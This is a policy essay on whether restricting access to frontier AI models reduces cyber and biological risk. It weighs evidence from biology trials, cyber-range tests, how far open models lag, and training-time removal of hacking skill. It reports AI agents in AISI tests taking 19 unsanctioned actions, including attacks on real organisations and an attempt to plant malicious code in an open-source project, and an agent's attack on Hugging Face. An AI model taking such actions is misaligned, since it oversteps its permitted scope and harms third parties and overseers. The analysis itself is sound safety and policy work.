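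| Open-source frontier model | Time on EU supercomputers | Awarded before July 2026 | Build a European model in all 24 official EU languages |
| European equity fund | Size undecided | Consultations since 3 June 2026 | Make large investments in AI and other technologies |

The Blueprint is the closest of these to a promise of access, but it would create no new obligations for developers, and Anthropic could follow its guidance and still give ENISA access last. It would describe how to identify suitable organisations, from national authorities to research groups, and what security they need. Developers would ideally tell the EU about planned gated releases in advance.

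The Commission also wants the Blueprint to include measures for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model, and it will explore joint purchases of access by EU countries. Buying together might get Europeans a better price and earlier access, but it would not protect them from another order like the one in June. Even if 27 governments had bought a year's access to Mythos 5 in May, Anthropic would still have had to choose in June between breaking its contract and breaking American law. A useful fallback plan would therefore have to name substitutes that the US government can't block.

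Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, and the plan urges organisations to start using them for defence now. However, the Commission expects that as open models improve, they will bring frontier cyber abilities to criminals. The open-source model that the EU is supporting would pose the same danger if it reached the frontier, and its developers would then have to give the AI Office the same risk assessment as any American company.

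Building Europe's own frontier capabilities may take a long time. The Commission estimates that it will require "hundreds of billions" of euros, most of it from private investors. The €200 million for cyber research isn't meant for training frontier models, and it would equal only a thousandth of the total even if that were €200 billion. Virkkunen argued that not building European models would cost even more. The Commission was already worried about dependence before the American shutdown, having proposed the equity fund nine days earlier, on 3 June. In July it was still consulting on who would pay.

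## Does restricting access reduce the danger, and at what cost?

A government that keeps a frontier model from the public usually hopes to gain time for repairs before attackers have the same tool. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The model adds marginal risk, so people could do more harm with it than with what they already have.
2. Delay helps defenders more than attackers.
3. No equally capable model will soon be available elsewhere.
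4. Officials can choose the users competently and fairly.

If any of these is false, a restriction may achieve little or even do harm. For example, a list of approved customers mostly burdens honest people if criminals can download an equally capable model the same week. Some restrictions don't depend on this argument about a race between attackers and defenders. Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy, and China registers chatbots mainly to control the content they show the public.

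### A biology trial with 153 novices

Governments often cite biological weapons as a reason for caution. The risk that AI models add is hard to measure, because a model that answers exam questions well may be of little use in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

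The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

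| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The AI group also got further on average, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

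The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models added nothing. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

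The results also don't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and an expert might have noticed the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to get.

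Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A government that wanted to restrict a late-2026 model over biological weapons, or a developer that wanted to prove the model safe, would need newer evidence than this trial.

### Hacking is easier to test

Hacking happens on computers, so testers can watch a model carry out most of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved its hardest range by 1 December 2026, although the testers had not planted a flaw in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to install fixes within hours.

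Marginal risk is therefore better established for hacking than for biology. Much of it may come from more attacks rather than new kinds of attack. The NCSC had forecast that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging in the years to 2027 by improving existing methods, and that is roughly what it saw in the autumn of 2026.

### What defenders did with the head start

The best-documented gated release is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose first users had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so repairs are a better measure. On 3 November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne reported that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Horne credited AI with speeding up both discovery and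 repair (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

These numbers don't show how much restricting access contributed to the repairs. Some repairs may have come from restricted models, and others from publicly available ones or from ordinary work. A fair test would compare the flaws that partners repaired before a model's general release with those that remained unrepaired afterwards, but Horne's totals don't separate the two.

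Users also have to install each repair. Suppose a gated model finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. The program's maker publishes a repair after one month, and in each month after that, half of the remaining hospitals install it. If criminals get an equally good model four months after the discovery, 125 hospitals are still exposed. If they get it after seven months, only about 16 are.

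Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. This is much easier than finding the flaw from nothing. A criminal with a weaker model could then attack hospitals that had not updated, without waiting for a model as capable as the restricted one. The delay gained by restricting access therefore helps organisations that update quickly far more than those that don't.

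Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and by late September no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). This could mean that the defenders' head start worked, or only that attackers were slow to adopt the new tools.

### Attackers with cheap models and resold access

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were using security-testing software in which an AI agent searches a network for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The most common such program at the time was Artex. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency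 seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness. The agents were finding forgotten keys and unprotected connections that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

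Three weeks earlier, officials had said that attacks were not yet rising in step with the discovery of flaws. Both statements can be true, because attacks that use AI can become more common without a matching rise in attacks on newly found flaws.

The November finding weakens the case for restriction in one way. These attackers didn't need Mythos, so keeping it from the public did nothing to stop them, and fixing an obscure operating-system flaw doesn't protect a company that has left a password on a public website. But the finding doesn't show that the restrictions failed. The attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, as they would be if restrictions had kept the best flaw-finding models from them. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April.

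A list of approved users would probably not be enough to restrict access. Developers would also have to find and close resellers' accounts, or the list would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can let an agent try anything, but a hospital's automated defence could shut down the hospital's own systems by mistake. If Chismon is right, early access would help defenders offset this disadvantage. A few months of early access may not be enough, though, since hospitals also need staff, newer equipment and permission to interrupt their services.

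### Kimi K3 against the American frontier

A restriction in one country delays the danger only until others publish an equally capable model. In July 2026, the British and American governments' testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched the model but before it published the weights. They published their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), seven days after the launch.

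The first test used 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages. The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The model had to follow a 32-step path through the network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the previous best open model at hacking, and with the most capable American models.

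| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the browser engine's code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, published by The Decoder, reports that GLM-5.2 never achieved full control. Full control, the most serious outcome, means that the attacker can run any code on the target. On this evidence, American restrictions still protected an ability that no downloadable model had in July.

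Kimi K3 could still do harm. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying the network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. If one in ten were its true success rate and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures. Still, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

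Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, also found rapid progress. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes the model as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions and better at recovering when an approach failed. In research on software flaws, however, Kimi K3 did not get as far as a proven attack.

### How many months behind?

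Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. Three of the estimates below concern hacking. They come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI. For general ability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until an open model reaches a closed model's earlier score.

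| Estimate | Ability | Open models compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, late 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
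| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The delay seems to be somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability, which slightly favours restrictions aimed at hacking. But the delay for hacking had shrunk. AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In the hospital example, a three-month delay would leave 250 of the 1,000 hospitals exposed, twice as many as a four-month delay.

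Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is a weak forecast, partly because some open developers learn from closed models and might slow down as the gap narrows.

AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag may not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If it does hold, open models would reach that level between August and November 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 clearly had not reached it in July, and Moonshot said in October that K3's successor still trailed the best closed models at hacking.

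Restrictions may themselves have lengthened the time rivals need to match a restricted model's hacking ability. The Decoder raises distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A model trained this way can copy only the abilities those answers contain, so safeguards that block hacking requests might also keep the skill from being copied. This is plausible, but the test scores alone can't confirm it.

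Price matters as well as ability. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Those attempts wouldn't help against a target that the model can never break, but the attacker could use them to try the same simple attack on 71 companies.

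The third premise therefore holds only for months. That can justify a short restriction with a plan for using the time. It does little to justify a permanent list of approved users for a closed model, because the same ability will probably be publicly available while the list is still in force.

### Taking the skill out of the model

Developers can also make a model less useful to attackers while leaving it open to everyone. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, as fears about AI hacking grew. It removed cyberattack material from the model's initial training text and later training exercises, and said it did not want to publish weights that raised the absolute limit of cyber ability, according to InternetUA (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

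Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the released version solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a programming test, nearly the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would have to publish the uncut version's score to show that the cuts did not reduce the model's programming ability.

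In Moonshot's in-house test, the released model was slightly worse at hacking than an open model from DeepSeek, while the uncut version would have been better than DeepSeek's. For marginal risk, the small gap between the released model and DeepSeek's matters more than the large improvement over Kimi K3. If the test is a fair measure, Moonshot avoided giving attackers a better open tool than they already had.

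This approach needs no list of approved users and no official to choose them. It also works for open-weight models, although users can restore part of the skill by retraining the model. But it takes the same skill away from defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software for flaws, and removing the skill presumably makes its model worse at this.

A developer could combine the two methods by giving approved defenders the full model and everyone else a weaker one. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But it used external safeguards, which a jailbreak might defeat, whereas Moonshot changed how its model was trained.

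### Can officials choose well?

Officials have to judge both the model and the people who want access to it, and they have a better record on models. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared within a week of the launch and included an explanation of its tests and their limits, so outsiders could question the result.

In 2026, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during AISI's cyber tests, including attacks on real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI knew of no real-world harm, but it treated the matter as a serious security incident and, to its credit, disclosed it. If one of the most experienced government testers could not contain these models, a new agency with early access to dangerous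 models might add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

There is far less evidence on how well officials choose users, because the United States keeps its criteria secret, even those that would not help an attacker. This secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could favour large banks and technology companies without being corrupt, because they deal with them regularly and may never have heard of the few volunteers who maintain a program that all those banks use. Political conflict makes the problem worse, because without a published standard nobody can rule out a political motive, as with the June order against Anthropic.

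Gated releases exclude small firms and researchers partly because of cost. Partners have to meet security requirements, which a large company can assign to an existing team but a university laboratory may be unable to afford. Some researchers, including AISI's team that studies the internal workings of models, need the weights themselves. The NTIA made a similar point in 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

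Restricting access can also weaken defence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by an OpenAI agent in July. A rule that limited capable open models to an approved list of users could leave a future target without such help.

Restrictions on publishing also raise a problem of free expression. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged American rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A panel of federal appeal judges found in 1999 that the rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. The free-speech argument is harder to make for model weights, because people can't learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers as they can by reading source code, although researchers do study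 weights to learn how a model works. A limit on one dangerous skill would affect much less speech than China's registration tests, which directly cover what a chatbot may say about politics.

These are serious objections, but someone has to choose who gets access to a gated release, and if officials don't, the developer usually will. A developer has reasons to favour its largest customers or companies it has invested in. Officials may know from intelligence reports which power companies are under attack, and they can put a small water utility ahead of a profitable client. They are also, at least in principle, answerable to the people a mistake would harm, most of whom have no contract with the developer.

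The American process of 2026 gave officials this role without rules that would let others check their choices. The fourth premise was therefore poorly supported, though a legislature could do more to strengthen it than any of the other premises.

### Costs that nobody has measured well

Restrictions have interrupted or delayed access to models. Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly nineteen days in June, about 20 organisations had GPT-5.6 before everyone else, and Chinese developers usually waited two to five months for registration. These figures don't measure the effect on innovation. There appears to be no published estimate of the research or products lost to any of the three restrictions, so neither supporters nor opponents can say how large the loss was.

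Prices are a partial measure of what users would lose if governments restricted open models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. A company that spent $6,000 a month on the open model would have to pay $10,000 for the same use of the closed one. How much it lost would depend on whether it needed the slightly better model.

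Use of open models was also growing quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They report that Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. A ban would have disrupted many businesses, but volume doesn't show how much of that work was new or how much could have moved to another model.

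Some of the benefits that supporters of open models describe would remain if governments restricted only frontier models. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a program that lets East African farmers diagnose a sick cassava plant on a phone without a signal. A model small enough to run on a phone is far less capable at hacking than frontier models. A rule's effect on such projects would depend on where officials set the threshold and whether they defined it by dangerous abilities or simply by openness.

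Researchers could measure some of the drawbacks of restricting access in future gated releases by comparing security firms that narrowly qualified for early access with similar firms that narrowly missed it, and counting the flaws each group repaired and the products each launched. Officials would have to keep records of which firms applied and why some were refused. Simply comparing firms that had early access with all other firms would mislead, because officials and developers choose partners that are already unusually capable.
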